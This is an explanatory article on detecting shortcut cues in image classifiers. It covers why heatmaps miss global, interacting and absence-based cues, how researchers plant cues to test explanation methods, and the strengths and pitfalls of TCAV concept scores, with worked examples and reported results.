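# Testing image classifiers for cues that heatmaps cannot show: concept scores, attribute edits and counterfactual images

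## Cues without a location, and how to plant one

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as cat or dog, or the five grades of arthritis in a knee X-ray. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which pass the image through a series of layers. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, called its activations. The last layer gives one score, or logit, per class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score.

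Training adjusts a network until its scores match the labels on the training images. Nobody specifies which features of the image it should use, so it can come to rely on any feature that correlates with a label, even if that feature has nothing to do with the task. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) mentions a network for detecting hip fractures whose decisions depended on the type of scanner used for each X-ray. Such a network can score well at the hospital that supplied the training images and fail at another. A feature like scanner type is usually called a "shortcut" or "spurious cue".

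To catch a shortcut before a classifier is deployed, investigators often start with a heatmap, which scores each pixel's contribution to a prediction. Heatmaps work well for some cues but miss others. For those, researchers have developed scores that measure a classifier's sensitivity to a named concept, edits that change one attribute of an image, and generated images that differ from the original just enough to change the decision. To test these tools, researchers need classifiers whose cues they already know, and the standard way to get one is to plant a cue.

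### What a heatmap can show

Heatmaps also go by the names "saliency map" and "feature attribution". The simplest kind uses a derivative. For an image x and a class j with score F_j, it gives each pixel the value

M(x) = |∂F_j(x) / ∂x|

so a pixel is bright on the map if a small change to it would change the score a lot. Nguyen, Pham and Vo (2025), in *xAI-CV*, a survey of the field, trace the later methods back to this one. Some average the derivative over noisy copies of the image to get rid of speckle, and some add it up along a path from a blank image to the real one. Grad-CAM, probably the best known, works from the activations of a late layer, which gives a coarser map that follows objects better. These methods differ in sharpness and stability, but in the survey's phrase they all address the question "Where does the model look?"

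Looking through heatmaps can be enough to raise suspicion of a cue that always appears in the same place. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) includes an exercise in which the reader adds a marker to one corner of the training images of one class, then trains a classifier. The classifier scores 98.0% on test images with the marker and 63.0% on test images without it. On marked images, the brightest point of the simple gradient map falls in the marked corner 96% of the time, and Grad-CAM's does so every time. On images without the marker, the brightest point still falls in that corner 56% of the time for the gradient map and 92% for Grad-CAM. For a second classifier, trained without any markers, it rarely falls there.

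A heatmap doesn't show what it was about the highlighted pixels that mattered to the classifier. As Nguyen and colleagues point out, a highlighted patch on a bird's head is compatible with a classifier that responds to beaks and with one that responds to bright areas. In *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment*, Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari (2023) used three methods to draw heatmaps for two face classifiers, one for "big nose" and one for "pointy nose". The maps highlight the same area, the nose, but the two classifiers respond to it in nearly opposite ways. When the researchers altered face images to lower the pointy-nose score, the big-nose score rose, in one test set by an average of 0.86 for each unit that the pointy-nose score fell.

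The heatmap part of this comparison is a single illustration, and the two classifiers share every layer but the last, which may make their maps more alike than usual. But a toy example shows that the problem is general. Suppose one classifier's score is the average redness of the pixels on an animal, and another's is their average brightness. Both scores respond equally to every pixel on the animal and ignore the background. Heatmaps usually merge the three colour channels into one value per pixel, so both classifiers produce the same map, with an evenly bright animal on a dark background. Colour, brightness, surface texture and the shape of an object's parts all occupy the same pixels, so a map with one number per pixel cannot separate them.

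### Three kinds of cue that a heatmap misses

A global cue is a property of a whole image or object rather than of a small region. Examples are brightness, blur, colour and the stain on a microscope slide. Suppose a classifier separates beach photographs from forest photographs by overall brightness. If its score is the average brightness of a 224 by 224 image, each of the 50,176 pixels has the same weight, 1/50,176, and the heatmap is a uniform grey. *Explaining in Style* (2021), which presents a method for generating counterfactual images, also criticises heatmaps for failing to show such cues, and gives size and colour as examples. In the user study *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), participants who saw heatmaps talked more about legs, tails and outlines, while those who did not talked more about colour and background. The paper suggests that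 heatmaps may prime people to discount anything the maps do not highlight.

Global cues can also enter a dataset by accident. In *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) trained a detector to tell genuine product-review photographs from AI-generated ones. It scored 0.9999 on a measure where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0.09. But the genuine photographs were all WebP files and the generated ones were all JPEGs, and each format leaves faint compression traces across the whole image. When the team re-encoded the generated test images as WebP, the detector's score fell to 0.7254. The same re-encoding changed the scores of five public detectors by at most 0.07, so it had not simply destroyed the evidence that the images were AI-generated.

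The team first tried to fix this by re-encoding the generated images in the training set as well, and the retrained detector scored very well on re-encoded test images. But it assigned generated files in their original format a median probability of 0.0004 of being fake, because it had learned to use traces of the team's own encoder as the sign of a fake. Giving both classes the same final encoding fixed most of the problem. No spot on any photograph would have revealed the encoding cue, before or after the first repair.

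An interacting cue is a feature whose effect on the prediction depends on the value of another feature. Green skin is good evidence that a banana is unripe and poor evidence about an apple, so a ripeness classifier ought to use colour differently for the two fruits. Write f(a, b) for the score when feature A is present (a = 1) or not (a = 0), and likewise for B. The features interact if

f(1, 1) − f(0, 1) ≠ f(1, 0) − f(0, 0)

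that is, if switching A on makes a different amount of difference with B than without it. A heatmap of a single image cannot establish this. Compare a classifier whose score is a + b with one whose score is a × b, on an image where both features are at 1. The derivative with respect to each feature is 1 in both cases, so the two maps are identical. But take B away, and A still counts for the first classifier and has become worthless to the second.

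An absence-based cue is a feature whose absence raises the score of a class. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, use two dog breeds as their example. A classifier can recognise an Irish setter partly by its snout and feet, and partly by the lack of a snout like that of a Sussex spaniel. Doctors reason in a similar way when they rule out a disease because a telltale symptom is missing. Formally, a unit in the network encodes the absence of a concept, for a given image, if adding the concept would lower the unit's activation:

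f(image with the concept) < f(image without it)

A heatmap assigns scores only to the pixels of the image at hand, so it cannot score a spaniel snout that is absent from the photograph of the setter. Heatmaps can show inhibition when the inhibiting object is in the image, because many methods can give negative scores to parts that count against a class. Other methods, as Hesse and colleagues note, keep only the size of the score and discard the sign. But an investigator who wants to understand the setter class will naturally look at pictures of setters, which lack the relevant object.

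### Planting a cue and proving that the classifier relies on it

Nobody knows every cue an ordinary classifier relies on, so nobody can tell whether an explanation method is right or wrong. Researchers get around this by planting a cue. They add a feature of their choosing to the training images of one class, then train a classifier on the full set. If the classifier comes to rely on the feature, a good explanation method should reveal it.

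Adebayo and colleagues planted cues in X-rays of hands, X-rays of knees and photographs of ten dog breeds. The cues were a hospital's text tag, a pattern of vertical stripes and a blur over the background. The hand X-rays fall into five classes by bone age, and they pasted the tag, for example, onto every hand X-ray in the pre-puberty class.

Then comes the step that is easy to skip, which is to check that the classifier took the bait. The measure they use is the spurious score. For a cue c tied to class j, it is

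SC(c, j) = P( prediction for x with c added = j | prediction for x without c ≠ j )

The score for class j is how often the prediction moves to j when the cue is added to images that lack it and that the classifier puts in some other class. A classifier counts as reliant, or a "spurious model" in the paper's terms, if its score for one of the planted cues is above 0.85. It counts as clean if the score is below 0.1 for every class and all three cues, which means fifteen separate scores for the hand X-rays.

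Suppose a classifier puts 200 of 1,000 untagged test X-rays in the pre-puberty class. The condition on the right of the formula excludes those 200. The researchers paste the tag onto the other 800, and 720 of them switch to "pre-puberty". The score is 720/800 = 0.90, so the classifier is reliant on the tag. If a second classifier switched only 40, its score would be 0.05, which is low enough for a clean classifier provided the other scores are low too. If the researchers had kept the first 200 images in, the second classifier would have put 240 of the 1,000 tagged images in the pre-puberty class. That could be misread as a score of 0.24, although 200 of the 240 were already in that class without the tag.

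The wide gap between the two thresholds is sensible if the aim is to have clear-cut cases for testing other methods, but it means the resulting experiments are about strong reliance. A classifier with a score of 0.4 counts as neither reliant nor clean, though a hospital would surely want to know about it. The score is also an average over images. An interacting cue that flipped the prediction for every X-ray of a left hand and for none of a right hand would score about 0.5, the same as a cue that flips the prediction for a random half of all images.

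Another way to show that a classifier relies on a cue is to break the link between cue and class in the test data and see whether performance falls. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, planted a translucent watermark on 80% of dog pictures and 20% of cat pictures. In a second experiment they planted a global cue, darkening half of a set of animal pictures and lightening half of a set of vehicle pictures. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that the classifier ranks a random member of one class above a random member of the other, so guessing scores 50%.

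| Planted cue | Test images with the cue still tied to the class | Test images with the cue equally common in both classes | Test images without the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | 92.3% | 79.0% | 86.3% |
| Lightness | 96.8% | 64.3% | 87.0% |

Classifiers trained on data in which the cue was uninformative scored between about 85% and 90% on all of these test sets, so the drop to 64.3% indicates real reliance on the cue. Removing the cue from all the test images (last column) produces a much smaller fall than scattering it at random over both classes, probably because AUROC depends only on how the classifier ranks images. If no image carries the watermark, all the scores shift in the same direction and the ranking largely survives, whereas a watermark on half the cats and half the dogs disrupts it. An investigator who tested only on cue-free images would see the lightness classifier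 lose about 10 points and might conclude that its reliance was modest.

The same experiments show that heatmaps can be misleading even when the cue has a location. Clark and colleagues ran five heatmap methods on two groups of classifiers. The watermark had been informative in training for one group but not for the other, where it had appeared equally often on cats and dogs. In both groups, pixels in the watermarked area received roughly twice the average importance whenever the watermark was present. Across the two groups, the presence of a watermark in the test image accounted for 61 to 70% of the variation in that importance, depending on the method. Whether the watermark had been informative in training accounted for only 2 or 3%. In the lightness experiment, four of the five methods gave more importance to lightness in brighter pictures, whatever the classifier had learned.

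This seems to conflict with the corner-marker exercise, in which the heatmaps did distinguish the classifier with the shortcut from the one without. But the textbook uses the simple gradient map and Grad-CAM, neither of which is among Clark and colleagues' five methods, and it looks only at where the map peaks, while they average over the whole watermarked area. It is therefore too early to conclude that heatmaps never track what a classifier has learned. Still, a bright watermark on a heatmap is weak evidence that the classifier relies on it, unless the investigator has also seen the map of a classifier known not to.

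### A planted cue is not always a cue the classifier uses

Contaminating the training set with a cue does not prove that the classifier uses it, because a feature can correlate with the label and still play no part in the classifier's decisions. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) observe in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* that how much the classifier relies on such a feature depends on the network's architecture, the course of training and even the random initial weights.

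The face classifiers provide an example in which no cue was planted. "Male" and "big nose" are strongly correlated in the training labels, and so are the classifiers' predictions for the two attributes. Yet when Cohen and colleagues altered images to change one of the two scores, the other moved only a little, and they conclude that the classifier had not exploited the correlation. "Pointy nose" and "smiling" are only weakly correlated in the labels, but altering an image to change the "pointy nose" score also changed the "smiling" score. Correlations in the training data can therefore mislead in both directions, and the only safe way to find out which cues a classifier relies on is to test the trained classifier itself.

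### Two4Two, a dataset with a table of true importance

The spurious score suits a cue that is either present or absent, but many properties vary by degree, and several may matter at once. Schuessler, Weiß and Sixt (2021) designed the Two4Two dataset for such cases. Their program renders pictures of two abstract animals from a short list of parameters. Sixt and colleagues then used it to plant two biases in one classifier and measure how much each parameter mattered.

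The animals are called Peeky and Stretchy. Each has eight blocks, four in a row for the spine and four for the legs. One pair of legs is always in an extended position. The other pair slides along the spine, inwards for Peeky and outwards for Stretchy. Its position is a number from 0 to 1, at most 0.52 for Peeky and at least 0.48 for Stretchy. Between 0.48 and 0.52, an animal is equally likely to be either. This overlap is deliberate, because if the legs always identified the animal, a classifier would need no other cue and might not use a planted one.

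The remaining parameters are the animal's colour (red to blue), the shape of its blocks (cubes to spheres), the background colour, and the animal's position, rotation and bending. Sixt and colleagues biased the animal's colour and block shape in different ways.

In the ambiguous zone, Stretchies are more often red and Peekies more often blue, and this difference gradually disappears outside it. Learning colour can therefore improve a classifier's accuracy in cases where the legs don't clearly indicate the class.

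Block shape carries no such extra information. Clear Peekies (leg position below 0.45) have mostly cubic blocks and clear Stretchies (above 0.55) have mostly round ones, but the shapes are evenly mixed among the animals in between. Shape therefore correlates with class across the whole dataset but doesn't help classify the ambiguous animals.

The designers put both biases on the same pixels, those of the animal's body, specifically to challenge heatmaps. The program can also produce interacting cues. Schuessler and colleagues give the example of a colour that predicts the class only when the animal is rotated beyond a certain angle.

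Because the program controls every parameter separately, the researchers could render pairs of images that differed in only one parameter and compare the classifier's outputs. They tested a classifier with 96.7% accuracy on test images and recorded how often the predicted class flipped, how far the logit moved, and how consistent the direction of that movement was.

| Parameter changed | Biased in the data? | Predictions flipped | Median change in logit | Directedness (R²) |
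|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | Defines the class | 41.7% | 2.493 | 0.933 |
| Animal colour | Yes, with extra information | 7.1% | 0.886 | 0.751 |
| Block shape | Yes, without extra information | 3.9% | 0.577 | 0.307 |
| Background colour | No | 2.6% | 0.523 | 0.006 |
| Rotation (yaw) | No | 3.5% | 0.669 | 0.001 |
| Bending | No | 3.6% | 0.605 | 0.000 |

The last column gives R² for a straight line fitted to the change in the logit against the change in the parameter, using all the pairs for that parameter. R² is the share of the variation in the logit change that the line accounts for. A value near 1 means that moving the parameter in one direction reliably moves the score in one direction. If the value is near 0, the direction of the parameter change doesn't help predict the direction of the score change, at least not with a straight line.

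The flip rate alone would be misleading. Changing the block shape flips 3.9% of predictions, but bending the animal, which has no connection with the class, flips 3.6%. By median change in logit, shape ranks below both rotation and bending. Almost any change to an image shifts the score slightly, which is enough to flip the prediction for the few images very close to the boundary between the classes. Flip rates for the parameters that the researchers left unbiased run from about 2.3% to 3.6%, which gives an idea of the noise, and the rate for block shape is barely above that range. The R² for block shape is 0.307, against practically zero for all the unbiased parameters, which shows that the classifier did learn something about shape.

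R² on its own would mislead as well, because it doesn't measure the size of an effect. A parameter that always moved the logit in the same direction by a thousandth of a unit would have an R² near 1 but would almost never change a decision. For colour, the two columns together suggest that the classifier uses the cue consistently but that it decides only a small share of cases. That share should be small, because if leg positions are roughly uniform between 0 and 1, only about one animal in ten has its legs between 0.45 and 0.55, and outside that range the leg position is clear enough to outweigh the colour. The 41.7% for legs is close to the maximum of about 50%, assuming each new leg position is drawn independently, because about half of the draws would leave the animal in its original class.

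Even with both columns, the table can miss a cue whose effect depends on another parameter. Suppose blue raised the Peeky score for animals tilted to the left and lowered it by the same amount for animals tilted to the right. The fitted line would be flat and R² would be close to zero. Colour would then seem to cause unusually many flips in random directions, although its effect on each picture would be predictable from the tilt. Changing one parameter at a time and pooling the results gives only that parameter's average effect, which can be zero even when its effect on individual pictures is large. The table also describes only one trained network. Another network trained on the same pictures might rely more on block shape, or ignore it.

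### Cues with a name and cues without one

All of these measurements require knowing what to change. Computing a spurious score requires a procedure for adding the cue, and the Two4Two table has a row for background colour because the program has a setting for it. Researchers who plant a cue always know what to change, but an investigator with a finished classifier and a folder of photographs often doesn't.

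Adebayo and colleagues describe an engineer who receives a network for detecting knee arthritis and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital tag in the X-rays. If she suspects the tags, she can compare the network's scores on X-rays with and without them, or paste tags onto clean X-rays and see whether the scores change. If she doesn't suspect them, she has to find a cue that nobody has named, and methods that detect the tag when someone tests for it may not alert her to it. Concept scores and attribute edits are suited to testing a suspected cue, because both require naming the cue first. A counterfactual image can be generated without naming a cue, but someone then has to look at what changed and work out what to call it.

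## Scoring a concept the investigator can name

Suppose an investigator suspects that a dog-breed classifier relies on blurred backgrounds. No unit in the network is labelled "blur", but she can collect some photographs that are blurred and some that are not. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) showed how to score a concept from such photographs. Their method, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), estimates how often the score of a class rises when the network's activations move in the direction of the concept.

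### From example images to a score

The procedure has six steps.

1. Collect images that show the concept and a second set that does not, usually random photographs. Neither set has to come from the training data, and Kim and colleagues sometimes managed with 30 images per concept from a search engine.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations at one chosen layer. Each image becomes a point in a space with one dimension per unit.
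3. Fit a linear classifier, which is a flat boundary between the two groups of points.
4. Take the vector perpendicular to the boundary, pointing towards the concept images. This is the concept activation vector, or CAV.
5. For each image of the class under study, work out whether a tiny step along the CAV would raise the class score.
6. Count. The TCAV score is the share of images for which it would.

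Write f(x) for the activations that image x produces at the chosen layer, h_k for the rest of the network, which turns those activations into the logit of class k, and v for the CAV, scaled to length 1. The sensitivity in step 5 is a directional derivative:

S(x) = lim (ε → 0) [h_k(f(x) + εv) − h_k(f(x))] / ε = ∇h_k(f(x)) · v

and the score in step 6 is

TCAV = (number of class-k images with S(x) > 0) / (number of class-k images)

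In a layer with only two units, two sharp photographs might produce the activations (1, 4) and (5, 1), and two blurred ones (4, 8) and (8, 5). The boundary that leaves the widest gap between the pairs is the line 0.6a₁ + 0.8a₂ = 6.3, so the CAV for blur is (0.6, 0.8). If the rest of the network computes the score for "pug" as 4a₂ − ½a₁², the gradient is (−a₁, 4) and the sensitivity to blur is 3.2 − 0.6a₁. For five photographs of pugs with a₁ equal to 1, 2, 3, 4 and 7, the sensitivities are 2.6, 2.0, 1.4, 0.8 and −1.0. Four of the five are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.8.

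A score of 0.8 means little on its own, because any two sets of images will yield some vector. If two random sets gave the vector (0, 1), the sensitivity would be 4 for every pug and the score would be 1. Swapping the two sets would reverse the vector and change the score to 0. Scores for random vectors can therefore be extreme, but they average about 0.5. Kim and colleagues refit the CAV many times, typically 500, with a fresh batch of random images each time, and use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5. In one layer of a standard network, a high score for "dotted" in the zebra class failed this test. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) use a variant that compares the concept's scores with those of vectors fitted to pairs of random sets.

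However, every refit reuses the same concept images, so passing the test doesn't show that another collection of blurred photographs would give the same score. *ICON decomposition* (2026) warns that small changes to the examples can shift scores substantially.

### Why the score needs no location

None of the six steps refers to a place in the image. Kim and colleagues call the sensitivity a "per-concept scalar quantity computed on a whole input", in contrast to the per-pixel values of a heatmap. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) adds that a concept can be encoded across the whole image. If all the concept images are dark, the boundary in step 3 can separate images by darkness, just as it would by the presence of a hospital tag.

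Concept scoring is promising for global cues because it gives texture and colour cast separate vectors and scores, even when they occupy the same pixels and a heatmap cannot separate them.

Scoring a concept this way depends on the chosen layer having a roughly straight direction for the cue. The investigator can check this by measuring how well the boundary separates concept images that she held back from the fitting. Kim and colleagues found that colours were easy to separate at every layer of the network, while objects and people became easier to separate in later layers. High accuracy shows only that the layer contains information about the cue, so the investigator still needs the derivative to test whether the class score uses it.

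### The caption experiment

Kim and colleagues tested their method on a cue they added themselves, a caption at the bottom of pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers. They trained four networks, each on a different version of these pictures. In one version every caption named the right class, and in each of the others they replaced a different share of the captions with random words.

They tested each network on pictures without captions to find out what it had learned. If accuracy stayed high, they concluded that the network was using the image. They then made one CAV from ordinary pictures of each class and another from captions surrounded by shuffled pixels. The TCAV scores followed the accuracy closely. For cabs, the image concept's score and the accuracy without captions were high in every network. For cucumbers, both rose as the captions became less reliable. Fifty online workers who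 saw heatmaps of the same networks picked the more important of the two concepts 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The result made a good case for the method in 2017, but it has limits as a test of reliance on a cue. High accuracy without captions shows that the network can classify from the image alone. The caption could still influence it, since a network that can use either might change its answer when someone writes "cucumber" under a cab. The caption also has a fixed place, and the researchers knew both candidate concepts in advance. It took another experiment to test a more diffuse cue and an investigator who doesn't know what to look for.

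### Tag, stripe and blur

Adebayo and colleagues ran that experiment on the X-rays and dog photographs to which they had added a hospital tag, a stripe pattern or a blurred background. They used the spurious score to sort their classifiers by whether each relied on the added cue, then made three comparisons.

- The **known-cue measure** uses a reliant classifier and images that contain the cue. It compares the explanation with the correct one, which gives all the importance to the cue.
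- The **unknown-cue measure**, which they call "cause for concern", uses images without the cue. It compares the explanations of a reliant and a clean classifier. If these look alike, an investigator who has only ordinary images will notice nothing.
- The **false-alarm measure** makes the same comparison on images that do contain the cue. If the explanations look alike here, the clean classifier appears to rely on the cue as well.

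The heatmap comparison uses a visual similarity index that equals 1 for identical images and is usually far below 0.1 for two random ones. Adebayo and colleagues treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. The table gives the range over four heatmap methods.

| Images and cue | Known cue (should be high) | Unknown cue (should be low) | False alarm (should be low) |
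|---|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays, tag | 0.65–0.81 | 0.35–0.75 | 0.51–0.68 |
| Hand X-rays, blur | 0.13–0.21 | 0.24–0.64 | 0.47–0.51 |
| Knee X-rays, tag | 0.47–0.76 | 0.32–0.66 | 0.45–0.69 |
| Knee X-rays, blur | 0.13–0.31 | 0.22–0.67 | 0.33–0.58 |
| Dogs, tag | 0.71–0.88 | 0.39–0.64 | 0.59–0.73 |
| Dogs, blur | 0.29–0.35 | 0.33–0.71 | 0.47–0.73 |

Heatmaps did reasonably well on the tag when it was in the picture, but badly on the blur. They also tended to highlight a tag that the classifier ignored, which fits what Clark and colleagues found for watermarks.

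The team tested concept scores on the hand X-rays and the dog images. The ordinary concepts for the hands were six regions that a radiologist inspects to judge bone age, such as the wrist and the finger joints, with 325 images per concept. For the dogs, they included floppy ears, head type and colour. The team computed TCAV scores for these concepts and for the planted cues, refitting each CAV 100 times, and tested at the 5% level whether two sets of scores came from the same distribution.

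When the team included the planted cue among the concepts, the scores revealed reliance on the tag and the stripe but not on the blur. When the team compared only the ordinary concepts, the test found no difference between reliant and clean classifiers for any of the three cues. For example, a classifier that relied on the hospital tag had much the same scores for wrists and finger joints as one that did not.

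The false-alarm result is harder to interpret. The test again found no difference, which should count against the method under the measure's own definition. But Adebayo and colleagues use this result and a comparison of averages to conclude that the clean classifiers showed no reliance on the planted cues and that TCAV is less prone to false alarms than heatmaps.

The failure on blur matters most for global cues, though the blur in this experiment is better described as diffuse, since it covers the background and leaves the rest of the picture sharp. The team chose all three cues to be "spatially localized" so that they could say what a correct heatmap would look like. The experiment doesn't establish why the scores missed the blur. Perhaps no layer had a straight direction for background blur. The cause may also be that TCAV measures the effect of an infinitesimal step, while the spurious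 score measures the effect of adding the whole cue. If the class score is flat for slight blur and jumps once the blur is strong, the classifier can rely fully on blur and still have a sensitivity near zero on every sharp image.

### Telling reliant and clean classifiers apart

A similarity of 0.37 between the heatmaps of a reliant and a clean classifier is hard to interpret without a baseline. Two clean classifiers that started from different random weights might also produce heatmaps with a similarity of 0.37, so the low score alone doesn't show that an investigator would notice the reliance.

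Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, make this objection and support it with two kinds of artificial heatmap: ideal ones, which highlight a planted stripe exactly when they should, and pure noise. On the known-cue measure, the ideal heatmaps scored 1.000 and the noise scored 0.965. On the unknown-cue measure, their scores were almost the same, at 0.991 and 0.996.

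Their alternative is to train a network to tell, from an explanation alone, whether a classifier relies on a planted cue. For each cue, they trained 100 reliant and 100 clean classifiers, then trained the network on explanations from 70 of each. The Explainer Divergence Score is the network's accuracy on explanations from the remaining 60 classifiers, computed on images it was not trained on. A score of 50% is no better than guessing. The ideal heatmaps scored 82% and the noise 51%.

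They then tested real explanations on two sets of simple pictures, dSprites (flat shapes) and 3dshapes (rendered solids). The cues were a small square in a corner, a vertical stripe, and a global cue, noise on every pixel. Each cell shows the dSprites score first, then the 3dshapes score.

| Planted cue | Heatmaps | Most influential training images | Concept extraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 79.9% / 100% | 88.7% / 67.5% | 71.5% / 59.5% |
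| Stripe | 83.1% / 99.6% | 88.1% / 86.7% | 70.7% / 72.0% |
| Noise | 71.7% / 98.7% | 79.5% / 70.3% | 74.4% / 56.9% |

All the scores are above chance. On 3dshapes, the judge could identify a noise-reliant classifier from its heatmaps 98.4% of the time, even when the picture contained no noise and belonged to a class unrelated to the noise. Cardozo and colleagues say that a person would see no obvious sign of the cue in such maps.

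Reliance on a cue, even a global one, therefore affects a classifier's explanations of ordinary images. This qualifies the claim that explanations are uninformative when the cue is unknown, but the result is of limited use to an investigator. The judge had learned from 140 classifiers, half of which relied on the same cue it was later used to detect. An investigator who has a single finished classifier and no idea what is wrong with it has no such training set, and to create one she would have to know which cue to plant.

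The experiment also did not test TCAV. The concept method in the last column predicts from a network's activations which concepts an image contains, but does not measure how the class score responds to them. It did best on images that contained the cue and scored 56% to 65% on cue-free images from the other classes.

### The choice of layer

Steps 1 to 6 leave several decisions to the investigator, and different choices can lead to opposite answers. Nicolson and colleagues studied this with a synthetic dataset called Elements. Each picture contains four objects, each with a shape, a colour and a texture, and the classes are combinations such as "solid red squares". Because nearly every combination has a class, a network can reach high accuracy only by using the right properties, and theirs reached 99.98%.

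For the class of solid red squares, the concept "cross" had a positive influence according to the fourth layer of the network and a negative one according to the fifth. The boundaries for shapes were more than 93% accurate at both layers, so a poor fit does not explain the conflict. To see how common such conflicts are, the team defined a consistency score:

consistency = | 2 × (share of layers with a TCAV score above the random average − 0.5) |

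The score equals 1 if all layers agree on the direction of the influence and 0 if they are evenly split. If three layers agree and one disagrees, it is 0.5. The average was 0.84 for Elements and 0.87 for a standard network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Even splits were rare, at 5.5% of cases in Elements and 2.1% in ImageNet, but 23% and 14% of cases scored 0.5 or less.

Some disagreement between layers is unavoidable. Networks commonly replace negative activations with zero between layers. Suppose a CAV adds 2 to a certain unit. If the unit stands at 5, the next layer receives 2 more. If it stands at −3, the next layer receives zero either way. No single vector in the next layer can reproduce both effects. Nicolson and colleagues prove that two vectors in different layers can have the same effect on every input only if the computation between the layers is linear,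 or linear plus a function that repeats exactly once per CAV length. They consider the second case unlikely in a real network. CAVs for "striped" at two different layers therefore represent somewhat different things, and the team recommends computing scores at several layers.

Aslam, Chattha and colleagues (2026), in *E-TCAV*, prove that once only a linear step remains before the class score, every image has the same sensitivity to a concept. In the two-unit example, if the pug score were 4a₂ − a₁, the sensitivity to blur would be 2.6 for all pugs, whatever their activations. The TCAV score for a single CAV can then only be 0 or 1. Nicolson and colleagues skip these last layers for that reason. Aslam and colleagues use them because one multiplication replaces a calculation for every image, and they propose the result as a substitute for scores from the few layers before. They report that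 the agreement between those layers and the last one, defined as 1 minus the average difference in TCAV score, is mostly above 0.75. But a difference of 0.25 can reverse the conclusion, since a score of 0.60 means that moving toward the concept raises the class score for most images, while 0.35 means that it does so for only a minority.

Delzer and Bender (2026) advise in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that deeper layers usually suit high-level concepts, but that the best layer depends on the concept and the network. An early layer may well work better for a global cue such as a colour cast.

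### Locations and other concepts inside the vector

Although the score needs no location, the CAV can contain one. In convolutional networks, the commonest type for images, a layer's activations form a grid, with a list of numbers (the channels) at each position. The CAV has an entry for each of these numbers, so Nicolson and colleagues could compute its length at each grid position (i, j):

N(i, j) = √( Σ_d v(i, j, d)² )

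where d runs over the channels. When the stripes in the concept images could appear anywhere, the average N was even across the grid. When the stripes were always on the left, N was large on the left and close to zero elsewhere, so the right half of the image contributed almost nothing to the TCAV score. For the class "striped triangles on the left", the concept "stripes on the left" scored high, while "stripes on the right" often did not differ from random.

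This matters for diffuse cues such as blur. Photographs with a sharp subject and a blurred background would probably yield a CAV with most of its weight away from the centre, while photographs blurred all over would probably yield one with more even weight. Both CAVs would be labelled "blur", but a classifier could be sensitive to only one of them. Plotting N is an easy way to check which one the investigator has built. In a test on a melanoma classifier, Nicolson and colleagues made a CAV for dark borders around the skin image and found that its weight was concentrated at the top. Randomly flipping the concept images hardly changed that pattern, but it made the CAV's decision boundary more accurate and the scores significant at more layers.

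A CAV can also contain a second concept, a problem Nicolson and colleagues call entanglement. In one version of Elements, every red object was a triangle, although triangles could have other colours. The concept "red" then received a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles", which it had not done when colours and shapes were independent. Because the network recognised all 2,374 test images with striped triangles, Nicolson and colleagues infer that it probably did not use redness. That is plausible but not certain, since redness is perfect evidence of a triangle in this dataset and a network could use it alongside shape without making mistakes. Testing the network on a red striped square would show whether it uses redness.

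The choice of non-concept images also matters. When the melanoma team used random skin images for this set, its boundaries for medical concepts were only 50 to 65% accurate. Using images that experts had marked as lacking the concept raised accuracy to between 60 and 75%. But the new CAVs were often most similar to those of their opposites. For example, the CAV for "regular blood vessels" was closest to the one for "irregular blood vessels", probably because both concepts shared one set of non-concept images. Although the TCAV scores looked sensible and were mostly consistent across layers, Nicolson and colleagues decided that nobody should interpret them.

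### Counting signs

The last step of the procedure discards the size of the sensitivities. In the two-unit example, the positive values were 2.6, 2.0, 1.4 and 0.8, but the TCAV score would still have been 0.8 if they had been a thousand times smaller. A high score means that moving toward the concept increases the model's output for the class on most images of that class, even if only slightly.

Counting signs also makes the score erratic for concepts that hardly matter. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, model the measured sensitivity of an image as its true value plus an error that shrinks as the investigator adds more example images. If the true value is zero, the measured one is positive half the time no matter how small the error gets. More data makes the CAV more stable and leaves the vote a coin flip. They propose replacing the vote of 0 or 1 with

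Φ( S(x) / τ(x) )

where τ(x) is the standard error of the sensitivity and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A sensitivity of 0.1 with a standard error of 0.2 then counts as 0.69 instead of 1, and a sensitivity of 1.0 with the same error still counts as practically 1. Under their model, this is the probability that the true sensitivity is positive. It repairs the coin flip but doesn't measure importance, because with enough example images even a minute positive effect will count as nearly 1.

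The method of fitting the boundary also affects stability. Aslam and colleagues found that much of the variation between runs came from the usual method, a support vector machine, which fits the boundary with the widest gap between the two sets. Scores varied less with a CAV based on the covariance between activations and concept labels. For a concept that is either present or absent, this CAV has the same direction as the difference between the two sets' average activations. Delzer and Bender also prefer it because it is less sensitive to noise.

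A recent test on skin images shows how much these weaknesses matter in practice. Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, trained 16 classifiers, each to detect one known feature, such as pigmentation or blood vessels. They matched the training images so that six other features barely differed. TCAV passed if the known feature had the highest score, significantly different from random, in at least six of eight settings. It passed for 11 of the 16 classifiers and failed for all four that used a vision transformer, a newer type of network.

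The team also computed TCAV scores for melanoma classifiers and compared how the scores ranked the concepts in pairs of classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. The two rankings had an average correlation of 0.32, where 1 would mean the same order. Some of this disagreement could be genuine, because retraining may change what a classifier relies on. But a simpler method, which predicts the classifier's output from measured concepts, gave an average correlation of 0.98 on the same pairs.

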